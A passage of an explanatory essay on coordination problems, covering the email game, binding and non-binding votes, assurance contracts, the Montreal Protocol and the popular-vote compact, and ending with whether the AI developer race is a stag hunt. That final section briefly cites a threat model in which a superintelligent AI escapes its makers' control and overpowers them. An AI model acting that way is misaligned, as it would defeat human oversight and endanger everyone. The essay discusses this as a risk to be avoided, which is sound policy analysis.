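3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost or Joanna's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because Joanna's computer sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. If it didn't arrive, Joanna is hunting hare. Lizzi's chance of having company is therefore at most 49.7%, less than the 5/9 she needs, so she hunts hare too.
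4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she faces the same odds. Either it got lost, in which case Lizzi is hunting hare, or Lizzi's reply did. Joanna hunts hare.

The argument repeats for every number of messages. On mornings with a stag, an average of 99 messages get through, and both women still hunt hare. A more reliable network would not help, because the chance in step 3 stays just below one half. But the result depends on hare being risk-dominant. If a hare were worth 4, Lizzi would need only a 44% chance that the other woman would join her, so both could hunt stag after the first message.

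The women would do better without the confirmations. If Lizzi's computer sent a single message and Joanna's wasn't set up to reply, Lizzi could be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and both could hunt stag. With confirmations, a woman who doesn't receive one has reason to worry that her last message was lost.

### How much people need to know

Real people coordinate with much less than common knowledge. As noted earlier, they rarely reason through more than three layers of what others think, so two people who had exchanged twenty confirmations would be unlikely to trace their doubts back to the first message.

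Even careful reasoners can coordinate if a mediator informs both players, as in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*. Suppose the mediator writes to Lizzi and Joanna separately, and each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Whoever receives one is 99% sure that the other has too, which is far above the 5/9 she needs, so both can hunt stag. A commenter on the forum post *Contra common knowledge* suggests calling this weaker condition "common belief", meaning that each person is confident enough that the others know, that the others are confident too, and so on.

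However, Morris (2002) finds in *Faulty Communication* that the email problem can persist in a more realistic setting, where larger numbers of people hold public meetings but never all meet together. Each meeting creates common knowledge among those present, but they may still doubt what people at the other meetings know.

Gathering the whole group together avoids this. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies such as coronations and festivals work partly because people take in the message and also see everyone else taking it in. He thought this helps explain why so many rituals take place in circles, where participants can see each other's faces. He also argued that advertising during the Super Bowl, the most-watched sports event in the United States, suits products that people want only if others buy them too, such as a new type of computer,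 because viewers know that millions of others are seeing the same advertisement.

A public statement is not enough to coordinate people if it points to an outcome they dislike. Crawford describes an experiment in which players could not talk but all received the same non-binding suggestion. Pairs followed the suggestion 98% of the time when it pointed to one of several equally good and fair outcomes, at most 25% of the time when it pointed to an inefficient outcome, and 16% of the time when it favoured one player over the other.

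## Can a vote settle the matter?

A group that can talk can also vote, and what the vote achieves depends on whom it binds. In a straw poll, people say what they intend and then do as they like. In a binding vote, the losers have to go along with the winners. Many treaties and associations have a rule that binds only those who accept it.

### When the result binds everyone

Suppose it takes three of the five hunters to catch the stag, and only those who hunt it share it. They hold a secret ballot. If at least three vote for stag, all five must hunt it. Otherwise, they all hunt hare. The table compares what you gain by hunting stag without a vote with what you gain by voting for it.

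| Others who choose stag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from hunting stag, no vote | −5 | −5 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Gain from voting for stag, binding vote | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone gets 5 if the vote fails and 9 if it succeeds, so voting for stag is weakly dominant. Unlike pressing the blue button, voting for stag carries no risk, so the confidence a player needs that enough others will do the same falls from 5/9 to zero.

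A vote can pass with fewer supporters than the hunt needs hunters. If the hunt needs all five, a majority vote is still enough, because the two who voted against have to come too. Without a vote, you would have to be 86% sure that each of the others would come.

A binding vote also prevents free riding when everybody shares the benefit, because nobody can stay behind and collect 14. But someone who wants to free ride still has a reason to vote no if he expects three volunteers to hunt even if the vote fails.

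Everyone voting no is still an equilibrium. If nobody else will vote for stag, your vote cannot change the result, so you gain nothing by switching. But the equilibrium is fragile, because any chance that exactly two others will vote yes gives you a reason to vote yes too. It is more stable if voting yes has a drawback. For example, if the embarrassment of voting yes in public would lower your payoff by 0.1, voting yes is worthwhile only if there is at least a 2.5% chance that your vote decides the result.

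### How large should the majority be?

So far all five hunters have wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that their shares of the stag are worth 12, 10, 9, 7 and 3 to them. The last hunter's value is low because he has a bad leg and hates long chases. A hare is still worth 5 to each, so the first four would gain a total of 18 from hunting the stag and the fifth would lose 2. Someone also proposes a boar hunt, worth 7 to three of the hunters and 1 to the other two. The three would gain a total of 6, and the other two would lose a total of 8.

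| Votes needed out of 5 | Chance of passing if each is 80% likely to vote yes | No votes needed to block | Most people forced to take part | Stag hunt | Boar hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 3 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 74% | 2 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 33% | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Unanimity protects the man with the bad leg, but it also lets him block a hunt that the others want much more than he dislikes. He could demand a payment of between 2 and 18 for his vote. The fourth hunter, who gains only 2, might then pretend to be reluctant as well. In large groups, unanimity is very unlikely. If 101 people are each 80% likely to vote yes, independently, the chance that they all do is about one in six billion.

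A simple majority rule stops a holdout from blocking the stag hunt, but it also approves the boar hunt, even though the losers lose more than the winners gain. Requiring four votes gives the right decision on both hunts here, but it would wrongly approve the stag hunt if the chase were likely to cripple the fifth man. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* describes an experiment in which groups of five chose a voting rule before learning how much they personally stood to gain or lose. When protecting the minority required an extreme rule, the groups tended to choose a more balanced one, and the losses were substantial.

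A vote can also let a majority leave the contributing to the minority. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups that elected a leader to set everyone's contributions generally contributed the full amount, but in some cases a bare majority free-rode on the other members' contributions.

The voting rule also matters when each player in a stag hunt is a team. In *Group Play in Games and the Role of Consent in Network Formation*, Charness and Jackson had teams vote on whether to play stag or hare against another team, and found that the voting rule mattered more than the payoffs. To see how this could happen, suppose each member of a two-person team is independently 70% likely to vote for stag. The team then hunts stag 49% of the time if both must agree and 91% of the time if one vote is enough. In the running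 example, the other team needs to be at least 56% confident that this team will hunt stag, so the voting rule alone can determine whether hunting stag is worthwhile.

Requiring unanimity had opposite effects in two other experiments, probably because the voters were deciding different things. Sauermann (2014) found that groups contributed less to a public good under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, found that players contributed more when they all took part in a binding unanimous vote than when each decided alone. Such a vote assures each player that the others will pay, which a vote inside one team cannot do.

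### When the vote is only a poll

A non-binding vote is a form of cheap talk, so people can ignore it, but the count can still be reassuring. Suppose three hunters are enough to catch the stag, you voted to hunt it, and you expect those who voted against to stay away. Suppose also that the other yes voters decide independently whether to keep their word. The table shows how likely each of them must be to keep it for hunting stag to be worthwhile.

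| Result of the poll | Other yes voters | How many must keep their word | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4 | 2 | 42% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 2 | 54% |
| 3–2 | 2 | 2 | 75% |

In a binding vote, 3–2 is as good as 5–0. In a poll, a bare majority leaves no room for a single broken promise.

*Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods* (Kroll, Cherry and Shogren, 2007) compared binding and non-binding votes in a game where a player earns more by breaking a promise. Players in groups of five each had ten tokens per round. A token put into the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 2 but cost the giver a net 0.6. After ten rounds without voting, some groups could propose and vote on a contribution for everyone in each of the next ten rounds.

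| What followed a majority vote | Share contributed in the last round |
|---|---|
| No voting at all | 13% |
| Members could ignore the result | 23% |
| Members could ignore it, but others could pay to punish them | 79% |
| The result was binding | 100% |

Of the 54 proposals that won non-binding votes, 44 called for everyone to contribute everything, which was good for the group. But on average, 3.3 of the five members then gave less than the proposal required. When members could punish each other, only about one in ten did.

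The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so promises are harder to believe than in a stag hunt. A non-binding vote should therefore work better in a stag hunt. It should work less well if the stag hunt has a shared benefit, because a hare hunter then gains if his yes vote persuades three others to hunt stag.

### Voting to change the game

A group that cannot dictate what its members do may still be able to change their payoffs. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, let students vote on a fine that turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, two defectors earned 40 each, and a lone cooperator earned 10. The fine cut a lone defector's earnings from 60 to 48. The resulting stag hunt was very demanding, because a player needed to be about 94% confident that the other would cooperate before cooperating became the better choice.

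The 276 students played in groups of four, meeting in random pairs. After ten rounds they voted on whether to introduce the fine. A computer then either followed the majority or ignored the votes and decided at random. The students learned whether the computer had followed the majority, but not how many had voted each way. Only 53% voted for the fine. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round with the fine.

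| | The group chose the fine | The computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. The first row avoids this problem by comparing supporters only with other supporters, and the gap is still 24 points.

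One explanation is that supporters learn from a successful vote that others agree. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions in which they told some students that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine, although the computer had imposed it. Cooperation among the fine's supporters was 62.5%, so this knowledge accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. Perhaps a group's own decision creates a norm, or gives everyone a cue to cooperate.

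The evidence for the effect is mixed. Among groups that had split two against two, cooperation over the next ten rounds was 52% with a chosen fine and 44% with an imposed one, a difference that could be due to chance. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirms the effect in the 2010 data but finds none in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. That would make sense if voting helps mainly by changing what people expect of each other.

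Even after choosing the fine, most students would have earned more by defecting. Against a partner who cooperates 72% of the time, cooperating earns an average of 38.8 points and defecting earns 45.8. Voting for the fine and then defecting is also an equilibrium. Mutual defection earns each player 40 points with or without the fine, so a defector who expects everyone else to defect loses nothing by voting for it, and he gains if it leads others to cooperate. The seven groups that voted unanimously for the fine and got it cooperated much more often, 89% of the time.

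Nearly half the students voted against it. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for it, and Dal Bó's *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions* reports a further experiment suggesting that votes depend on how well people understand the game.

Voters may also be unwilling to give up a better outcome that they can't reach. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, had groups of five vote four times on whether to play a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt for the next five rounds. If everyone cooperated, each player earned 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8 in the stag hunt. If nobody cooperated, each earned 5 in either game. In the stag hunt, cooperating was worthwhile if at least three of the others did.

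All 20 groups began with the prisoner's dilemma, and ten never left it. Cooperation in that game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. Every group that tried the stag hunt was cooperating fully by the end of each five-round phase it spent in that game. The groups that had cooperated best in the prisoner's dilemma were the least likely to leave it, and so missed the higher earnings. When full cooperation in the stag hunt also paid 10, all the groups were playing it by the second vote.

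The votes in this experiment were public, which may have helped the players coordinate. Three votes were enough to choose the stag hunt, but three cooperators would have earned only 4 each, less than the 5 they could get by playing safe. They needed at least one of the players they had outvoted to cooperate too. An outvoted player who expected the other three to cooperate could expect to earn 6 by joining them.

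### Rules that bind only those who join

When nobody can force a minority to comply, a group can still offer a rule to anyone willing to accept it. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) gave four players 20 points each per round. Every point contributed to a common project paid each player 0.4 points. Players first said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then voted on whether to form the organisation, and it went ahead only if they all agreed. It cost 2 points to run. The table assumes that outsiders contribute nothing.

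| Number who volunteer | Each member's earnings | Each outsider's earnings | How often the volunteers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |

Without an organisation, selfish players each keep their 20 points. If three volunteers form one, each gains 3.3 points, but the outsider earns 44, so each would rather be the outsider. One standard prediction is that exactly three players join and the fourth free rides. In the experiment, however, the volunteers usually turned down a three-member organisation. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of unfairness. Because the same four people played together for 20 rounds, refusing could also have put pressure on the outsider to join.

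Organisations formed 43% of the time, and 83% of them included everyone. Contributions averaged 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups that had no chance to organise. When each contributed point gave each person 0.65 points, organisations formed 61% of the time, but the increase in contributions could have been due to chance. A rule for volunteers can therefore succeed, but the volunteers may reject it if anyone stays out.

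The outcome also depends on what the members negotiate. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways for four players with different resources and benefits to agree on investments in a joint project. The table shows total investment as a share of the best possible amount.

| What the players negotiated | Agreements enforced | Agreements not enforced |
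|---|---|---|
| Each player's own commitment | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each, which all must accept | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all, equal to the lowest proposal | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum works because raising the lowest proposal raises everyone's investment. Suppose the proposals are 40, 60, 70 and 80, so each player must invest 40. If the lowest proposer goes up to 60, all four players invest 20 more. Even if he gets back only 0.4 points for each point the group invests, he receives 32 for his extra 20, compared with 8 if he alone invested more. He also runs no risk of investing more than the others.

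The same rule would remove the risk from the minimum-effort game described earlier, in which a student who chose 7 could end up with 10 cents. If everyone's effort had to equal the lowest proposal, each student would earn 60 cents plus 10 cents times that proposal, and no one could earn less by proposing 7 than by proposing a lower number.

Players who tried to agree on a separate amount for each person succeeded only 43% of the time, because each wanted the others to pay more. When all four players had the same resources and benefits, an equal split was the obvious answer, and negotiating separate amounts worked as well as setting a common minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels compare these negotiations to the Kyoto climate talks, and they compare individual commitments to the Paris Agreement. They favour a common minimum price for carbon, but warn that the least willing country would then set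 the level for everyone. They suggest starting with a smaller group of willing countries and adding the rest later.

### The outvoted and the absent

A vote cannot by itself make the losers comply. The hunter with the bad leg would gain 2 by leaving to hunt a hare. The others can let him go if the stag hunt needs only four people, but if it needs all five, somebody has to impose a penalty greater than 2 for leaving. The other four need only assurance that enough hunters will stay.

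A vote also cannot bind people outside the electorate. Suppose the original five hunters, who each value a share of the stag at 9, also need a sixth man from the next valley, who has no vote. They vote 5–0 to hunt stag, and the result binds all five. If the sixth man hunts hare, the five get nothing, having bound themselves not to hunt hares. Voting for stag is therefore no longer safe, and each hunter should do it only if he thinks the probability that the sixth man will hunt stag is at least 5/9. The binding vote makes the five act as one player in a two-player stag hunt with the sixth man.

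## Can promises that depend on others' promises remove the risk?

The five hunters cannot outvote the man in the next valley, but they can make him an offer: "We will hunt stag if you sign a promise to join us. If you don't, we will hunt hare." They go after the stag only once everyone the hunt needs has signed, so nobody goes home with nothing. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to act that takes effect only if enough others make the same promise. Contracts and treaties often take this form, as do some AI companies' offers to pause development, which a later section describes.

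The condition matters even more when the other side would like to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a player who promises to cooperate whatever happens invites his partner to defect and take 10. If he instead commits to cooperate only if she does, she gets 9 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes this point, but adds that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct. Programs that can read each other's code, discussed later, can sometimes make them without outside help, but people usually need somebody to check the condition and enforce the promise.

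### Signing is safe, but so is staying at home

An assurance contract puts the promise in writing: "I will hunt stag if at least three of the five of us sign. Otherwise I owe nothing." Suppose a court enforces the contract and only those who hunt the stag share the meat. The second row of the table adds a bonus, explained below.

| Others who sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from signing | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
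| Gain from signing, with a bonus of 0.5 if the plan fails | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Without the bonus, signing never leaves you worse off, so it is weakly dominant, like voting for stag in a binding vote. But anyone who doesn't sign can still hunt hare.

Like a binding vote, the plan can still fail through apathy, because you have no reason to sign if you expect at most one other person to sign. A contract that needs more signatures can fail in more ways. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) counts more than 33 million equilibria for a contract that needs everyone in a group of 25 to sign, and the plan goes ahead in only one of them.

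As with the vote, even a small cost makes apathy harder to overcome. If the trip to sign costs you 0.2, signing is worthwhile only if you see at least a 5% chance that enough others will sign. The game is still a stag hunt, but the contract has lowered the confidence it requires from 56% to 5%. To reach that 5%, each of the others has to be only about 10% likely to sign if three signatures are enough, or 47% likely if the contract needs all five.

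Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, are more optimistic about refundable promises. In their example, neighbours each offer any amount they like towards a streetlight, and a collector returns all the money if the total is too small. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6.

1. Both offering nothing is an equilibrium, because neither would pay the full cost alone.
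2. Neither has any reason to offer 0.6 or more, since the light is worth no more than that to them. Each can therefore work out that the other will leave more than 0.4 to pay.
3. An offer of 0.4 or less can never get the light built. A larger one might, and the money comes back if it doesn't.
4. Both therefore offer more than 0.4, and in equilibrium their offers add up to exactly 1.

Bagnoli and Lipman prove that this reasoning works for any number of neighbours, as long as the light is worth more to them in total than it costs. But the proof requires everyone to know how much the others value the light, which Bagnoli and Lipman admit is a very strong assumption.

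It also relies on the project being all or nothing. Suppose one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, and each of two neighbours values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. If they fund both lights, at least one of them pays more than 1. He could give 1 less, lose only the second light, and come out 0.3 ahead. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by raising the money for one light at a time.

### A bonus for signing

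Tabarrok's remedy for apathy is to pay the signers if the plan fails. In the second row of the table, a sponsor promises each signer 0.5 if fewer than three people sign. This makes signing the better choice whatever the others do. Even if you expect everyone else to stay at home, you sign to collect the bonus, so everyone staying at home is no longer an equilibrium. When everyone signs, the hunt goes ahead and the sponsor pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which can prevent bank runs without the insurer ever having to pay.

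The sponsor can charge contributors when the plan succeeds. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a public good worth $100 to someone who has to pay $80 for it. If his payment is needed, he gains $20 when the plan succeeds, and he collects a bonus when it fails.

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested bonuses on groups of ten students. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each member, including those who gave nothing. Each student knew what the project was worth to them, but not what it was worth to the others. If the group missed the target, everyone got their money back, plus, in some versions, a bonus of 20% of what they had pledged.

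| | No bonus | Bonus for all pledges | Bonus for pledges in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when funding failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus payments per project | – | 21 | 13 |
| Sponsor's average return if the project cost 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

The difference in success between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but the early bonus was clearly cheaper. When students could earn a bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some groups then narrowly missed the target. The early bonus paid for itself if the sponsor keeps whatever the group raises above the cost of the project, as the last row assumes.

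*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) gives a limit on how generous the bonus can be. If the total bonus pool is no larger than the project's net value, the project always gets its funding in equilibrium. A larger pool could make failure more attractive than success. Even a small bonus can attract people who are betting on failure. One blogger promised to review a book if ten people sent money, but only nine did, and each made a $5 profit.

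A more serious problem is that sponsors rarely know how much people value a plan. Tabarrok also considers a case in which each person's private value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 101 people, the most profitable threshold is 51, a bare majority, and the plan then fails half the time even if it costs nothing to carry out. By his formula, the sponsor's expected profit is about 2, although the plan is worth about 50 to the group. A group a hundred times larger would increase the profit only about tenfold. The forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts are unlikely to raise much money unless the sponsor can find many people who value the plan above some minimum.

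When a plan's quality is in doubt, offering a bonus can signal that the plan is good. In an experiment in *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), a project went ahead only if two investors both backed it. Entrepreneurs knew whether their project was good, and offered a bonus for 70% of good projects but only 31% of bad ones. Good projects were funded 45.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% when a computer assigned the bonuses at random. Bad projects were funded about 13% of the time in both cases.

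### How many signatures to require

If everyone shares the benefit, the threshold is harder to choose. In the shared hunt described earlier, three hunters are enough, and someone who hunts hare while they hunt stag gets 14 instead of 9. The contract could still require more than three signatures before anyone has to hunt.

| Others who sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from signing if three must sign | 0 | 0 | +4 | −5 | −5 |
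| Gain from signing if all five must sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

If all five must sign, the contract fails when anyone refuses, so nobody can free ride. Tabarrok shows that adding a bonus then makes signing the best choice whatever the others do. If the contract needs fewer than five signatures, exactly the required number of people sign in his equilibria, and each person would rather be among those who don't sign.

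Suppose nothing indicates who should sign, so every willing person signs with the same probability. In equilibrium, this probability makes signing and staying out equally attractive. The next table shows how often the plan then succeeds, excluding failure through apathy.

| Signatures needed | All five are willing | One person will never sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 66% |
| 4 | 66% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

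Even the 48% in the first row is an improvement, because without a contract the only equilibrium of this kind was nobody joining. The best threshold is the number of people who are willing to join. Setting it one higher guarantees failure, and setting it one lower cuts the chance of success to about two thirds. If the drafter doesn't know whether there is a holdout, but the others will find out before they sign, it is better to require all five when the chance of a holdout is below about 25%, and four when it is above that.

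Large groups have trouble with either rule. If a plan needs 51 of 101 people, the same calculation gives it less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If it needs all 101 and each has a 1% chance of refusing, it succeeds 36% of the time.

Even after all five have signed, any one of them would gain 5 by leaving, because the hunt needs only three hunters. The contract therefore also needs a penalty greater than 5 and a way to detect who has left.

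### Letting each person name a condition

A group can let each member choose their own threshold instead of setting one for everybody. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism in which each person completes the statement "I am willing to contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total" with their own *k*.

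We can find out who must contribute by assuming that everyone will, crossing out anyone whose condition fails, and repeating until nobody else drops out. Suppose four people promise to contribute if there are at least 2, 3, 4 and 4 contributors respectively, counting themselves, and a fifth refuses to contribute. Crossing out the fifth leaves four, which is enough for all of them, so all four contribute. If one of the people who required 4 had required 5 instead, he would drop out too, followed by the people who required 4, 3 and 2, and nobody would contribute.

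This procedure finds the largest group whose conditions can all be met at once, whereas people who wait to see each other act can end up with a much smaller one. If the 100 people in Granovetter's altered crowd had submitted their thresholds as binding promises, all of them would have rioted instead of one.

A person can avoid the risk of loss by naming a number high enough to make contributing worthwhile. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people keep switching to better messages of this safe kind, the only stable outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Efficient outcomes can still include free riders. A later version lets people choose how much to give, with offers such as "I will give 5 if the total reaches 30". *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) reports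 an experiment in which almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when participants had complete information.

Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* that countries pass laws of this kind. In their example, country A offers to cut 1 billion tonnes of carbon for every 2 billion that the world cuts, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The offers add up to 34 billion, so all four become binding without a treaty. But if B, C and D had required a world total of 35 billion, none of the four countries would have to cut anything.

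Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, but they say real countries might need monitoring and sanctions. In a simple test, learning programs did better with the mechanism but fell short of the best outcome. Results from a more detailed climate model were inconclusive.

### The Montreal Protocol

None of these mechanisms stops a country from staying out if it will benefit anyway. The ozone layer shields every country from ultraviolet radiation, including those that keep using the chemicals that destroy it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits these chemicals, dealt with this in two ways. It would take effect in 1989 only if it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. Members then had a year to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and further trade restrictions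 followed.

Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. For example, suppose the hunters' contract takes effect once three sign. Everyone then shares the benefit, but each member stops trading with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 2 per member.

| Others who sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
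| Gain from signing, no trade ban | 0 | 0 | +4 | −5 | −5 |
| Gain from signing, with the trade ban | 0 | 0 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

With the ban, signing is weakly dominant again, even though only three people have to sign. The minimum membership also matters here, because an outsider gains 5 by staying out and would lose only 4 from a ban by two members, but loses 6 from a ban by three.

A threat to stop trading works only if members are willing to carry it out. In this case they had a reason to, because the ban also prevented production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members had to report their production and trade every year. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. China and India joined after the members agreed to create the fund. By 2009, every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

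It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the trade measures. American officials had estimated that cutting the chemicals would be well worth the cost to the United States even if no other country did so, and industry was developing substitutes. The temptation to free ride was therefore weaker than in most climate agreements.

### The National Popular Vote compact

Americans choose their president through 538 electors, and almost every state gives all of its electors to the candidate who wins that state. A state that joins the National Popular Vote compact promises to give its electors to the winner of the national vote instead, but only once the member states together have at least 270 electoral votes, a majority. A state that switched alone might help a candidate its own voters had rejected, without ensuring that the national winner became president. Once the compact takes effect,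 its members have enough votes to ensure that the national winner becomes president, whatever the other states do.

Virginia joined the compact in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners*). The compact now has 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, and needs another 48. *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, by National Popular Vote, which campaigns for the compact, cites an analyst who thinks these could come in 2027 from Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Those states have 61 votes in total, so the compact would still have enough if one of Arizona, Nevada or Wisconsin stayed out, but not if Michigan (15 votes) or Pennsylvania (19) did.

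Joining early is safe because the law has no effect until members hold 270 electoral votes. Even so, the compact has been gathering members since 2007 and still hasn't reached that total. The main obstacle seems to be disagreement rather than apathy or fear of acting alone. A conditional promise can reassure states that want the change, but it doesn't give other states a reason to want it. All 18 member states voted Democratic in 2024, and all five states on the suggested path voted Republican. Those five are also swing states, and the current system brings them much of the attention they get from presidential campaigns.

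The two agreements needed different things to back up their promises:

| | Montreal Protocol | National Popular Vote compact |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A treaty | Matching state laws that form an agreement between states |
| Verification | Annual reports on production and trade | Official vote counts |
| Protection against backing out | Trade restrictions on non-members | A ban on leaving between July 20 of an election year and the inauguration |

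The ban on leaving matters because a state government might want to quit once it saw that the compact would help the other party's candidate. The compact governs an election only if its members have at least 270 electoral votes on July 20 of that year. A state that tries to withdraw after that date remains bound until the new president takes office. Opponents argue that the compact also needs the consent of Congress. Because the compact's members have never reached 270 votes, no court has had to decide whether a state must keep its promise when its own voters chose the candidate who lost the national popular vote.

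## Is the race among AI developers a stag hunt?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, backed a petition for an international way to slow AI down. They acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It could equally be a stag hunt, if a company that was sure its rivals had stopped would stop too rather than carry on and win.

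Early work on the race mostly left this question out. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, every team builds and chooses only how careful to be. They found that teams can neglect safety when they are hostile to each other or know too much about a rival's progress. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could make companies spend too little on safety. They also looked at what would make cooperation easier, including more trust and a smaller reward for coming first.

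### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a treaty to hold back superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would be extremely unstable. If a government took the technology seriously enough to fear it, it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break the treaty and would fear that the other was about to.

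Hunter Ash, writing on X in 2026, added that nuclear deterrence is not a good model for the AI race. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but building a superintelligence amounts to using it. If a rival builds one in secret and controls it, other countries cannot respond by starting their own. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%.

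These arguments combine the temptation to win alone with the fear of pausing while others race. If winning alone really is better than a joint pause, the temptation makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. The fear is present in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, warns that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the thinking people do, may become a prisoner's dilemma "without intervention". Young says cooperation can last only if sharing research is valuable enough, inspections are cheap enough and punishments are harsh enough. But Young's proof assumes the race never ends. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that the arrival of AGI ends the game. A threat of later punishment does little to deter a developer who expects to have won by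 then.

### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of those who want to race and draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A country that tried to build it would then face three dangers:

1. A rival that saw itself losing would have reason to attack the project's data centres before it succeeded.
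2. An AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them little time to learn how to keep control.
3. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Secrecy doesn't solve the first problem. If rivals can steal the research, they keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. All three dangers reduce the payoff a country can expect from building alone. If that payoff falls below the value of a joint pause, the race is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma".

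Katzke and Futerman illustrate the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, each side should hold back if it is more than 1/9, or about 11%, sure that the other will, and they think that verification could be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation". Another of their examples requires much more confidence. The US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. The US therefore builds. On those figures, it should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too.

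Others doubt that racing is worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they seem and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish.

### A model with numbers

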